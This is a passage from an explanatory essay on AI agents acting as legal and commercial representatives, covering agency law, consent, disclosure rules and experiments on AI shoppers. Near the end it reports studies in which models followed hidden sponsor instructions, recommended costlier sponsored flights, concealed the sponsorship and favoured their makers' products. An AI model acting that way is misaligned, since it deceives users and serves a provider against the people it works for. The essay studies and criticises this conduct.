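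The administrator can approve a "blueprint", a template from which the organisation creates individual AI agents. According to Microsoft, all present and future agents made from the blueprint can inherit its permissions. These inherited permissions don't appear on the individual agent's record in the administrator's control panel, so someone who checks only that record could badly underestimate what the agent can do. Employees can't approve these agents themselves because the agents can't open a consent screen, according to Microsoft's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026).

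Employees can see which permissions an administrator has approved for an app on their behalf, but they can't revoke them, as Microsoft's *Edit or revoke application permissions in the My Apps portal* explains. Microsoft lets developers exclude sensitive permissions from inheritance, so an administrator has to make a new decision for each installation. An employer could insist on this for any agent that reads mailboxes.

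### Why an institution might get better terms

At $20 a month for each of 2,000 people, the employer pays the provider $480,000 a year, and the provider may rewrite a clause to keep that business. A homeowner who pays $240 a year usually has to accept the standard contract. The employer can also afford to hire someone who understands the contract. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the real obstacle for software shoppers was reading and understanding the licence terms, which they could reach easily enough. A large budget doesn't guarantee that anyone on the staff has this expertise, as the Australian councils discovered.

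Institutions might also protect people they don't represent. In *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), the law professor Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde made an early case for the informed-minority hypothesis, the idea that careful buyers protect other buyers. Their example is a shop with 100 customers, half of whom can tell a good product from a bad one that looks the same.

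Suppose the shop stocks 50 good radios and 50 bad ones. The 50 knowledgeable customers all want good radios. The other 50 choose at random, so about 25 of them also pick good radios, and the shop needs 75 good ones. If it stocks 75, the random choosers take about 37 of those, and the shop needs 87. It keeps running short of good radios and losing knowledgeable customers until it either stocks only good radios or gives up on those customers and sells only bad ones at a lower price. Either way, the customers who can't tell the difference no longer pay a good radio's price for a bad one.

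Contracts can work the same way if the seller offers everybody the same contract and three other conditions hold. First, enough buyers must compare terms as well as prices. Schwartz and Wilde suggest that where sellers hide a term in fine print, a regulator should presume that competition has failed if more than about a third of comparison shoppers ignore terms. Second, the careful buyers must want roughly what the others want. Third, the seller must be unable to tell careful buyers from the others cheaply. If it can, Schwartz and Wilde accept that the benefit to everyone else "would vanish".

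Institutions that buy AI agents probably meet the condition about numbers, since they bring in far more revenue than the few software shoppers who open a licence. They also read contracts, but may focus on price, security and their own liability. Their preferences can differ from those of the people who use the agent, as the discount for referral fees shows.

The last condition fails almost completely. Schwartz and Wilde reasoned that a shop selling cheap goods to many people couldn't afford to find out which customers were sophisticated. A company that sells AI online finds out when a customer chooses a business plan. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic began asking individual users whether it could train its models on their chats, with the setting switched on by default. Business customers were exempt. So the employer's lawyer may get good terms for the employer's own staff while a homeowner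 who buys a similar agent alone gets worse ones.

Gilo and Porat, two Israeli law professors, are more optimistic. They argue that strong competition over contracts, or even the threat of it, can produce fair terms when consumers are uninformed. That would help the homeowner if a rival provider could win customers by advertising that it takes no referral fees, but it would help less with a clause too obscure for any advertisement to make people care about it.

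### When the seller runs the menu

Retirement plans provide the best evidence of what happens when an institution relies on a seller to choose for its members. In a US 401(k) plan, employees choose from a menu of investment funds. The employer is ultimately responsible for the menu, but it often hires a fund company to help run the plan. That company earns management fees when employees invest in its own funds.

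In *It Pays to Set the Menu*, Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2015) looked for favouritism in these menus from 1998 to 2009. Their sample covered 2,494 plans with 9 million participants, according to their shorter account, *Are 401(k) Investment Menus Set Solely for Plan Participants?* (2015). In 76% of the plans, the trustee, which holds the plan's assets, was connected to a fund company. Most of these plans also offered other companies' funds. The same fund could therefore appear on one menu as the trustee's own and on another as an outsider's, so the researchers could compare its treatment on the two menus.

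Each year, plans dropped 25.5% of outsiders' funds whose returns over the previous three years were in the worst tenth, but only 13.7% of the trustee's own funds in that tenth. They dropped around 15% of funds in the best tenth, whether the funds were the trustee's or an outsider's. Plans still favoured the trustee's funds overall when the researchers adjusted for fixed differences between funds, so it's unlikely that those funds were simply better.

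The bad US share funds that trustees kept did not recover, though they should have if the trustees knew something that past returns didn't show. Those from the worst tenth lagged by about 3.96% over the next year, after adjusting for risk and investment style. An employee with $20,000 in such a fund would have ended the year with about $790 less than in a similar low-cost investment. The gap was smaller under a simpler risk adjustment that ignored style. The trustees' own funds as a whole did about as well as expected, so the harm fell on people who held the bad ones.

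Employees could have protected themselves by moving their money, but they mostly didn't. Money flowed into the trustee's own funds 27% faster than into outsiders' funds. Without the flows caused by adding or removing funds, the difference was 8%. So menu changes account for most of the difference, but employees' own choices added to it. Employees were also slow to leave the trustee's worst funds.

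The study doesn't show who proposed each change, because the employer and the fund company decide the menu together. It covers only listed companies' plans that offered the employer's own shares, and its data end in 2009. Pool and colleagues suggest that employers might tolerate favouritism because a fund company that can promote its own funds may charge them less to run the plan. The discount for referral fees would create the same arrangement between the employer and an AI agent's provider.

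### What employers have to tell people

An administrator's technical approval doesn't count as the employee's legal consent. In Europe an employer often doesn't need that consent, because the GDPR allows other legal grounds for using staff data. Regulators also doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their boss. The employer still has to tell employees what it is doing with their data.

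According to the law firm Linklaters, the Spanish data protection authority's February 2026 guide on AI agents requires organisations to tell people if an agent sends their data to new recipients, keeps it for a different period, transfers it to new countries or makes new automated decisions about them. Stephens (2026) reports in *Spanish data watchdog releases guidance on AI agent risk* that employers can be responsible for an AI agent's violations even when they don't actively control it. An employer therefore can't escape responsibility just because the provider runs the agent.

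The UK regulator's January 2026 report covers sensitive data, such as health information. An agent that reads a calendar full of hospital appointments could infer that someone is ill. NAVEX, a compliance company, explains that organisations should either tell people this could happen or restrict the agent so that it can't make such inferences. They also need a valid legal basis for using the information. Restricting the agent is usually better for the employee, because someone who learns about the inference from a notice may have no way to stop it.

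### Giving the people affected some control

The law could give an employer a fiduciary duty to its staff when it chooses an agent for them, but the retirement study shows why this may not be enough. US law already required those who controlled a plan to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries", yet trustees still favoured their own funds. They did so less after 2006, by which time Congress had reformed pension law and employees had sued several large employers. From 2007 to 2009, trustees treated their own average and good funds much like anyone else's, but the odds of their dropping one of their own worst funds were still only about half the odds for an outsider's. We can't tell from the study whether the lawsuits and reforms caused the change, and those years also included a financial crisis.

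A duty is easier to enforce if somebody measures the result. The employer could ask how often the refinancing agent recommends lender A, which pays the provider, and compare this with how often an agent with no ties to lender A recommends it to similar borrowers. If the employer hires a consultant to do this, it should check who else pays the consultant, given the conflicts GAO described among pension consultants.

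Staff could also elect representatives to negotiate for them. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, German law has presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert. The council therefore has authority and access to expertise, and employees can vote it out.

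Elected representatives can consent too broadly, though. Illinois requires companies to inform people and get their consent before collecting fingerprints, but lets a "legally authorized representative" be informed and consent for them. Workers at Southwest and United challenged the airlines' fingerprint time clocks, and the airlines replied that the unions had consented. A federal appeals court held that unions could consent for workers, according to Justia's *Miller v. Southwest Airlines Co* (2019). The court left a labour board to decide whether the unions had done so, possibly through a management-rights clause, which gives an employer general power to run the workplace.

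The same appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, later extended this reasoning to other unionised workplaces. The law firm Clark Hill describes a case in which the reasoning also defeated the claim of a driver who was on probation and hadn't joined the union. A general clause of this kind may never mention fingerprints, and the driver had no vote on it. For an AI agent, a union or works council should approve specific uses of data, and the employer should have to ask again before adding another.

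An individual opt-out would help an employee who disagrees with the majority, but only if there is another way to do the job. An employee who can't file expenses without the agent can't really refuse it. Opt-outs are also a weak protection against bad deals, because people have to notice the problem and act, and most of the savers in poor funds did neither. The employer should therefore turn the most sensitive uses off by default and let employees turn them on.

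### Rights the institution can't give away

Some decisions should stay with the individual, however good the institution's process is. Parents sued IXL Learning, which sells educational software to schools, alleging that it had collected and made money from their families' data without consent. IXL tried to force the parents into private arbitration under terms it had given to their school districts.

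IXL argued that the districts had acted as the parents' agents under COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy. The FTC (2024), which enforces COPPA, told the court that the law does not bind parents to every term a district accepts. According to K-12 Dive, the trial judge ruled later that year that neither COPPA nor general agency law made the districts the parents' agents in contracts with software companies.

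IXL also argued that the parents had ratified its terms. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit noted that there was no evidence that the parents had received the terms or expressly agreed to them, but it sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether each parent had ratified them. Miller Nash, a law firm, explains that parents may have tacitly accepted the terms if they knew about them and let their children keep using the software. Parents who say they had no choice because the school required it now have to prove that. According to Goldman's *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, the trial court must look at when each parent knew or should have known about the terms. The ruling isn't binding in other cases, but it shows how a term that an institution can't accept for someone may still bind them if they keep using the product.

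A clearer rule would stop an institution from waiving other people's personal rights and stop the provider from treating required use as agreement. European data protection law already sets some limits. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2024 that even an agreement between an employer and its works council must meet the GDPR's general requirements. For the refinancing benefit, the employer could divide the decisions as follows.

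| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Price, security standards and support | The employer |
| Access to shared company files | The employer |
| Access to individual mailboxes and calendars | The employer and an elected representative, for named uses, with private folders excluded |
| Referral fees from lenders | Each employee, before the agent compares loans |
| Access to an employee's bank records | Each employee, for each lender |
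| Giving up the right to sue the provider | Each employee, separately from any term needed to use the agent |

The employees' answers should go straight to the provider. If the employer could see who had agreed to share bank records, it would know which employees wanted to refinance, and might guess which of them were short of money.

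## Deciding whether an AI system can be the representative

Unlike a lawyer or an employer, an AI system can't agree to a mandate, owe a duty to the user or pay compensation for its mistakes. But it can read a 40-page loan contract for less than a dollar, so it may be the only affordable representative for everyday actions. Suppose the homeowner replaces the lawyer with an AI representative, separate from the AI agent that collects the loan offers, and lets it approve an offer. The homeowner needs to know what legal effect that approval has and whether the AI representative is good at the job.

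### A tool rather than a legal agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. Software isn't a person and can't agree to anything in the legal sense.

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's sole reporter (lead drafter), applies this definition in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She describes agentic AI as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and says it is not the legal agent of either, however independently it operates. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) explains that a legal agent also needs its own assets because it may have to compensate people for losses it causes.

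Adrian McCullagh reaches a similar conclusion from British, Australian and US law. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), AI systems can't give legal assent, take on fiduciary obligations or hold property. An AI representative therefore can't owe the homeowner a duty of loyalty, one of the usual conditions for relying on an adviser. A company could accept that duty for what the system does, and the mandate should name the company.

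Some scholars put less weight on whether the software is a person. *The Phantom Agent* treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" and uses agency law and related doctrines to attribute their conduct to the people behind them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) looks to software engineering, which it describes as arguably stronger than the legal means of disciplining a human agent. For example, a bank's server can be set to release no more than $240,000, while the law can usually only make a human agent pay for overspending afterwards.

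Technical limits are useful because the usual ways to keep a representative honest may not work on software. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be effective against systems that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret. Fear of losing a licence might lead a lawyer to turn down a kickback, but an AI system has no licence. It could also approve thousands of loans before anyone reviews the first one.

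### Does the user know what the AI system has read?

The rule of imputed knowledge, which treats the homeowner as knowing what their lawyer knows, depends on the lawyer being the homeowner's legal agent. If an AI representative is only a tool, the rule doesn't apply to what the AI reads. The lender then needs another argument, such as that the lender sent the notice to the address the homeowner provided.

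DeMott warns that treating AI systems as legal agents could have awkward results. The homeowner might count as knowing every material fact the system had processed, and perhaps facts it could reasonably have inferred. If the AI representative read 400 pages of documents in a minute, and page 312 mentioned that the lender can transfer the loan to another company, the homeowner would "know" this without having seen the page. DeMott also sees some advantages in applying the rule to AI, since it could simplify lawsuits and make the systems' opacity matter less.

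Mik is more cautious, because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains and it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows" from its internal numbers. This is a strong objection to imputing everything a system learned in training, but it is weaker for documents the system received while working for the homeowner, because a log can record which ones it opened. A court could limit the rule to those documents.

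Mik also disagrees with DeMott about apparent authority, which protects a counterparty that reasonably relies on how the user presented a representative. DeMott thinks this doctrine could help courts decide who is liable when people present an AI tool to others. Mik replies that the counterparty may not see the AI and its user as separate parties. A customer who talks to a shop's bot probably thinks of it as the shop. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. The doctrine fits even less well when two AI systems deal with each other.

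Mik adds that courts may not need apparent authority if the AI is a tool, because the person who uses a tool is already liable for it. This could be harder on users. If an AI representative accepted 6.25% when the homeowner's private limit was 6%, a court might treat the acceptance as the homeowner's own mistake, without asking whether the homeowner had done anything to make the AI seem authorized.

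### How two machines can make a binding contract

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that almost every US state has adopted in some form. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Suppose the homeowner's and lender B's systems complete the refinancing between them:

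1. The homeowner agrees to deal with lender B electronically and gives it the AI representative's address for loan documents.
2. Lender B's system sends the contract. It counts as received once it reaches that address in a form the system can process, even if no person knows it is there.
3. The AI representative approves the contract, and the AI agent adds the homeowner's electronic signature. The signature counts as the homeowner's act, just as an order from a company's stock-control program counts as the company's.
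4. The two systems complete the deal. A contract can form "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they agreed.

The homeowner could then owe a $4,800 penalty for repaying early even though no person on either side had read this contract. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Writing 27 years before DeMott's article, they also called the electronic agent a tool, but they expected that AI might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. The rule on contract formation is in force in Minnesota, for example, under the Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions*.

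This approval assigns responsibility, and a good AI representative might have caught a bad term. But the homeowner hasn't decided anything about this particular deal. The Act removes obstacles to electronic contracts and doesn't change the rest of contract law, so it doesn't make a machine's approval count as a person's informed consent. If lender B pays the provider a referral fee, a signed contract isn't good evidence that the homeowner waived the conflict of interest.

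The Act also leaves other disclosure laws in force. If a law requires a lender to display a notice in a certain way, the lender must still display it that way when software receives the notice. A sender that stops the recipient from saving or printing a record can't enforce that record against the recipient. An AI representative should therefore try to save every document and report any that it can't save.

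### Mistakes by the user's own software

Users can lose a protection by delegating. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 when ordering a $90 chair, and the shop's automated checkout offers no chance to correct the order. Under the Act, the shopper can escape the $990 order by promptly reporting the error and returning the chairs unused. But this relief covers only errors that a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the shopper's own AI agent orders 11 chairs, the shopper generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less certain.

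The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing on a procedure to detect errors. For example, they could agree that the shop will send back the quantity and total price for the buyer's system to compare with the original instruction. The buyer can avoid a mistaken order if the buyer's side followed the procedure, the shop didn't, and the procedure would have caught the error. This rule covers both human and machine errors. A provider could negotiate such a procedure once with a large retailer for all the provider's users.

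The European Law Institute (ELI), a nonprofit that drafts proposals for legal reform, has proposed model rules on "digital assistants" that would give users broader protection if lawmakers adopted them. Its members approved the rules on 15 April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Suppliers would have to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or let them opt out entirely. Other provisions deal with conflicts of interest and would require suppliers to warn users about trading partners that the suppliers know to be problematic.

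Under Article 22, an assistant's action might not bind the consumer if it departs from what people could reasonably expect. Suppose the homeowner asks for a 20-year loan and a malfunctioning AI representative accepts a 30-year one. The homeowner would have a good argument against being held to the 30-year loan.

But lender B may have done nothing wrong, and may already have paid $240,000 to the old lender. At the ELI's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably, and whether some of the suppliers' liabilities were too heavy. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that overly rigid obligations could undermine innovation. For a loan, lender B could ask the homeowner personally to confirm the amount, length, rate and early-repayment penalty. That takes a minute and would catch the 30-year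 mistake, but it would be too much trouble for a $12 purchase.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a follow-on project with the United Nations' trade-law commission, due to run until March 2027. The project will produce standard terms that companies could put in their contracts without waiting for new legislation. Who pays for a US AI agent's mistake is still unsettled. The law firm FKKS, in *Agentic AI Part II*, suggests asking which person or company was best placed to prevent the harm. When an agent malfunctions, that will often be the provider.

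### Should sellers disclose less to a machine, or more?

If an AI representative reads the disclosure, lawmakers could change what sellers have to disclose. Busch's *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* sets out two options. Busch also helped lead the ELI's project on digital assistants.

One option is to relax disclosure duties when an AI system is buying. The system can gather information from reviews, comparison websites and expert reports, so its user may need less help from the seller. Relaxing the duties would also save sellers money, which could lower prices. But a homeowner with a poor AI representative would lose the lender's explanation and get little in return. Busch warns that consumers would bear more risk and might not be able to tell how well their systems perform. Reviews are also a poor source for facts that only the lender has, such as what it pays a broker.

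The other option, which Busch prefers, is to require fuller disclosure in a format that machines can read. The lender would publish one complete file for all borrowers. A human borrower would ignore a file with 300 entries, but an AI representative could search it for what matters to its user. If the homeowner expects to move in 18 months, the representative could put the $4,800 penalty for repaying within two years at the top of its summary. For somebody who plans to stay for 20 years, it might put the total interest first.

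EU law has started to move this way. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish their terms in a machine-readable format. Digital product passports, which the EU plans to make mandatory for various products between 2026 and 2030, will contain details such as a product's materials and how to repair it. Few shoppers would read all this, but an AI agent could use it to exclude washing machines that can't be repaired.

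Machine-readable disclosure also makes an AI representative easier to check. If a file states the penalty for each month, an auditor can calculate the correct penalty for thousands of hypothetical borrowers and compare it with the system's answers. But even a long file can leave out an important fact, as the ABACUS documents left out Paulson's role. Lenders should have to complete specified entries, including payments to the provider, and remain liable for false ones.

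Rida warns against expecting more expertise from consumers who use an assistant, since the assistant may have caused the mistake with a faulty recommendation. This counts against the first option. Rida also rejects letting the software choose for the consumer or removing the person from the decision. Courts should instead examine whether the companies designed the assistant and the interface loyally.

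This is a good reason not to create a sophistication exemption for everyone who uses an AI system. The homeowner might have a free assistant that has never processed a mortgage. The case for relaxing a particular duty would be stronger if an independent test showed that a particular system handled the task well, because a lender would then know what it was relying on. Even then, the user should receive a short, readable notice of anything they could refuse, such as a referral fee, while the system uses the full file to check the deal.

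### What AI shoppers choose

Researchers have begun to test AI systems as buyers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES, in which AI models look at product pages and choose what to buy. The researchers randomly changed features such as price, rating and position on the page to measure how each affected the choice.

The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, generally favoured lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, but they differed sharply in how much weight they gave each one. Every model favoured the top row of the page, though they preferred different columns. Sellers could also gain substantial market share by making small changes to a product's description to appeal to AI buyers.

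The position effect is the clearest sign of a mistake, because moving a product up the page doesn't make it better. The other differences are harder to judge, because one shopper might reasonably pay $10 more for a higher rating and another might not. The researchers describe ACES as a way to study choices rather than a benchmark with correct answers. An AI representative therefore needs to know how much its user would pay for quality. Otherwise the user's purchases could change when the provider switches models, even though the user's tastes haven't.

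Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on both sides of a market. In a typical simulation, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses such as restaurants and home-improvement contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages, received proposals and paid. Because the researchers had assigned each customer's needs and each business's prices, they could calculate the best possible result.

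The strongest models came close to that result when the search tool gave them the right businesses to consider. With more realistic searches they did worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5, and from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4. The models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

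For a loan, accepting the first decent offer would defeat the purpose of contacting several lenders. But a designer can easily prevent this by hiding all offers from the AI representative until a deadline, then presenting them in random order. The simulation also used invented customers and businesses, so it shows that this error can happen but not how much it would cost real borrowers.

### Would people notice a weaker representative?

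For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model Claude interviewed them about which belongings they wanted to sell, what they wanted to buy, and how they wanted it to negotiate. AI agents then listed the items, made offers and agreed prices without checking back with the employees. In the run whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

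Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. When the same item sold in more than one run, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were around 12% of the average deal, which was worth about $22.

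Participants didn't appear to notice, rating the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 out of 7 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in another, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Asking for a tougher negotiating style didn't reliably change prices, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder.

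The participants were a small group of volunteers at an AI company, and may have been unusually friendly towards the technology and each other. Few people would check the price of a colleague's used bicycle as carefully as the terms of a mortgage. But borrowers may find it even harder to notice a poor deal, because they rarely learn what a better negotiator would have obtained. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an AI representative is competent.

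All three experiments used models from 2025. Their scores show which errors to look for, but newer models may make those errors much less often, or make different ones. Among newer tests, *Agentic Commerce World* (August 2026) offers an environment in which others can audit and verify what AI commerce agents do. *Preference Is Not Permission* (October 2026) tests whether an agent asks before buying when it should, a skill that a representative particularly needs.

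In that test, an AI shopping agent is told that the user wants it to complete the purchase and doesn't want to be interrupted unless it's truly necessary. The agent can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to checkout or buy it. It can also look for more information, ask a question or stop. The researchers score only the action the agent selects, so an agent that buys the wrong thing gets no credit for a thoughtful explanation.

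They also describe a safeguard in which a second, cheaper model is given the shopper's stated concern and the product information, but not the standing instruction to avoid interruptions, so that instruction can't push it towards approval. If the second model finds the information insufficient, the agent can only ask the user to confirm. For example, an agent might have a record of a shopper's favourite biscuits and nut allergy. If a new product's page doesn't mention nuts, the second model should stop the purchase, regardless of the shopper's preferences.

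### Which tasks to delegate

An AI representative can be useful even if it catches fewer mistakes than a lawyer. In the earlier example of a 5% chance of a $15,000 mistake, the lawyer's review saved $100 on average after the fee. An AI representative that caught only half of these mistakes would save $375 on average and cost almost nothing.

This calculation leaves out good loans that the system wrongly rejects and the lawyer's other benefits, including a duty of loyalty and possible compensation. It also assumes that the AI representative's mistakes are unrelated to the AI agent's, which may be untrue if both use the same model. But it shows why an imperfect AI review can be worthwhile for the many actions that no lawyer would see.

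The evidence supports delegating some tasks more than others.

| Task | Evidence | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking clearly dangerous commands | In Anthropic's 2026 test, its AI reviewer blocked 89% and human testers 13.6% | The AI representative can decide alone, with people checking a sample |
| Comparing products on price and ratings | 2025 models responded sensibly to both but favoured the top row | It can buy cheap, returnable items after seeing them in random order |
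| Bargaining over inexpensive goods | In December 2025, a stronger model improved prices by around 12% and users didn't notice | It can agree prices within a limit, and the provider should disclose which model it uses |
| Searching a large market | 2025 models did worse with more options and favoured early replies | It can collect offers until a deadline, then rank them |
| Accepting a mortgage | None of these experiments tested it | It can check the terms, but a person should accept |
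| Waiving a conflict of interest or choosing how long to borrow | Better performance wouldn't show what the user wants | It can explain the choice, but the user should decide |

### What would count as a qualification

A high score on a general AI benchmark, like a pass in an adviser's exam, helps narrow the choice of representative but doesn't show that the candidate understands this type of loan. AI systems can be tested much more thoroughly than people, because testers can give them 1,000 mortgages to review in an afternoon.

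A useful test would mix sound contracts with contracts that contain planted faults, such as a hidden penalty or a fee that appears twice. The tester should keep the contracts secret so that developers can't train a model on them, and should count both missed faults and false alarms. A system that catches all of 100 planted faults could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Catching all of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. These limits apply only to faults like the ones in the test.

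The tester should also check for the errors that researchers have already found. Three loan offers can be listed in six orders, and the system should choose the same loan in all six. It should also choose the same loan if the tester rewords a lender's description without changing the loan's terms. If the tester changes a term that matters, such as the rate after a reset, the system's calculation should change by the right amount.

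The test has to cover the whole system that people will use, including its instructions and its access to documents. A model that reads contracts perfectly can still fail if the provider's software gives it only the first 20 pages. Someone independent of the provider should run the test and publish separate results for each task, with the date and the exact version. For the refinancing, the homeowner would want a result such as "caught 291 of 300 planted faults in fixed-rate mortgage contracts, November 2026", along with the number of false alarms.

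A qualification should also name the company responsible for the system and state how much it will pay if the system misses a fault it was supposed to catch. A human adviser's licence can last for years because the same person keeps doing the work, but a provider can replace a model overnight. When that happens, the qualification should lapse, and the AI agent should go back to asking the user for consent until the new version qualifies.

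## Checking whose interests an AI representative serves

An AI representative could catch 291 of 300 planted faults in mortgage contracts and still steer the homeowner towards the lender that pays its provider. A loan can cost thousands of dollars more than the best offer even if its contract has no faults. To find out whose interests the system serves, someone has to examine how it chooses between acceptable offers and whether it has access to all of them.

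### The $25 that a spending cap misses

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but pays $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller.

Suppose the seller pays the provider a 5% commission. The provider earns $22.50 on the $450 purchase, and the user pays $25 more than they would have with the $425 offer. An AI representative that only compares the purchase with the mandate would approve it, because the price is $50 below the limit. It could object only if it had access to the cheaper offer and an instruction to prefer it.

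A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. In Riedl and Desai's example, a buyer sent to get 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000. The buyer can't charge the client $10,000 and keep the difference, because the benefit of the work belongs to the client. Developers usually train AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the $450 purchase can seem to meet all three aims. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to add loyalty as a separate aim.

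The same gap could cost far more in the refinancing. The homeowner's mandate allows any 20-year loan at 6% or less. If the agent receives offers at 5.8% and 6% and takes the one at 6%, the homeowner pays about $28 more a month, or roughly $6,600 over 20 years. The mandate should require the agent to choose the cheapest loan within the limits, and the log should list every offer the agent received.

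### How a provider's interests get in

A provider can influence an AI representative through training, without intervening in the transaction. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then adjust it towards the answers they prefer. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that pays extra for a phonograph because the seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent picked up in training. Many users would approve, but a user who asked for the lowest price would be paying more because of the developer's values. Fee agreements would not reveal this influence, because nobody paid a fee for it.

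A more direct influence is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a provider usually adds and users don't see. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, which Riedl and Desai discuss, put the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. This order makes sense for a shop's assistant, since a customer shouldn't be able to rewrite the refund policy. But in a system that represents the buyer, it would let one line about a preferred lender override the homeowner's request.

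Paid placement can also reach the system through the tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined public services that AI agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, the researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open services, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads collected carried an explicit "sponsored" label. About 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name, and 65% of the links hid their destination.

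Advertising is therefore rare in these tools, though the count is a lower bound because it leaves out services that require a login. It also gives a popular shopping tool the same weight as one that nobody uses. Users may not know that a labelled ad is an ad, because the label arrives as text that the model can leave out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each result include a standard field naming the advertiser and explaining the commercial relationship, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model writes.

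Owning an agent gives a company an incentive to influence its choices even when nobody pays for placement. In April 2025, Amazon introduced an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon gains data from those purchases and has a reason to favour its own products and advertisers, while users don't learn how the agent weighs the alternatives. Amazon's motive isn't evidence that the agent's choices are biased.

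Some evidence suggests that models favour their own makers' products. In coding experiments described in *The Quiet Bundling*, Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's software toolkit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's essentially every time. When the experimenters described the rival's product as the better option, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't. Models asked to design an evaluation also tended to pick themselves as the judge. The models may just have better information about their makers' products, but a user would get the same one-sided choice either way.

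If one company owns both the AI agent and the AI representative that reviews it, the company could secretly instruct both to favour lender A. The representative could then approve a choice it should question. The homeowner should ask the provider who owns each system and whether either has instructions about particular lenders.

### What models do when they have a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Hidden instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost about twice as much as the other option.

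In another experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and said that it was sponsored. This table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
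| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

The model that was least likely to recommend the sponsored flight was the most likely to leave out the sponsorship, so a provider needs to test for each problem separately. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stops, so a reviewer that checked only whether each statement was true would have missed the conflict of interest.

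The models also treated richer users worse. On average they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job, and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer. An AI representative handling the refinancing would have the homeowner's bank records and proof of income, so a tester should change the income and check that the recommendation stays the same whenever income shouldn't affect it.

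Instructing a model to be loyal doesn't reliably fix the problem. Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interests but left the sponsorship arrangement in place. Most models responded at least partly, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

A simple request from the user worked much better in *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a partial replication that tested ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0%. The homeowner could require a table of rates, fees and total costs before any recommendation. But the models in this experiment were given both flights, and a table can't include an offer that the provider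 has already removed.

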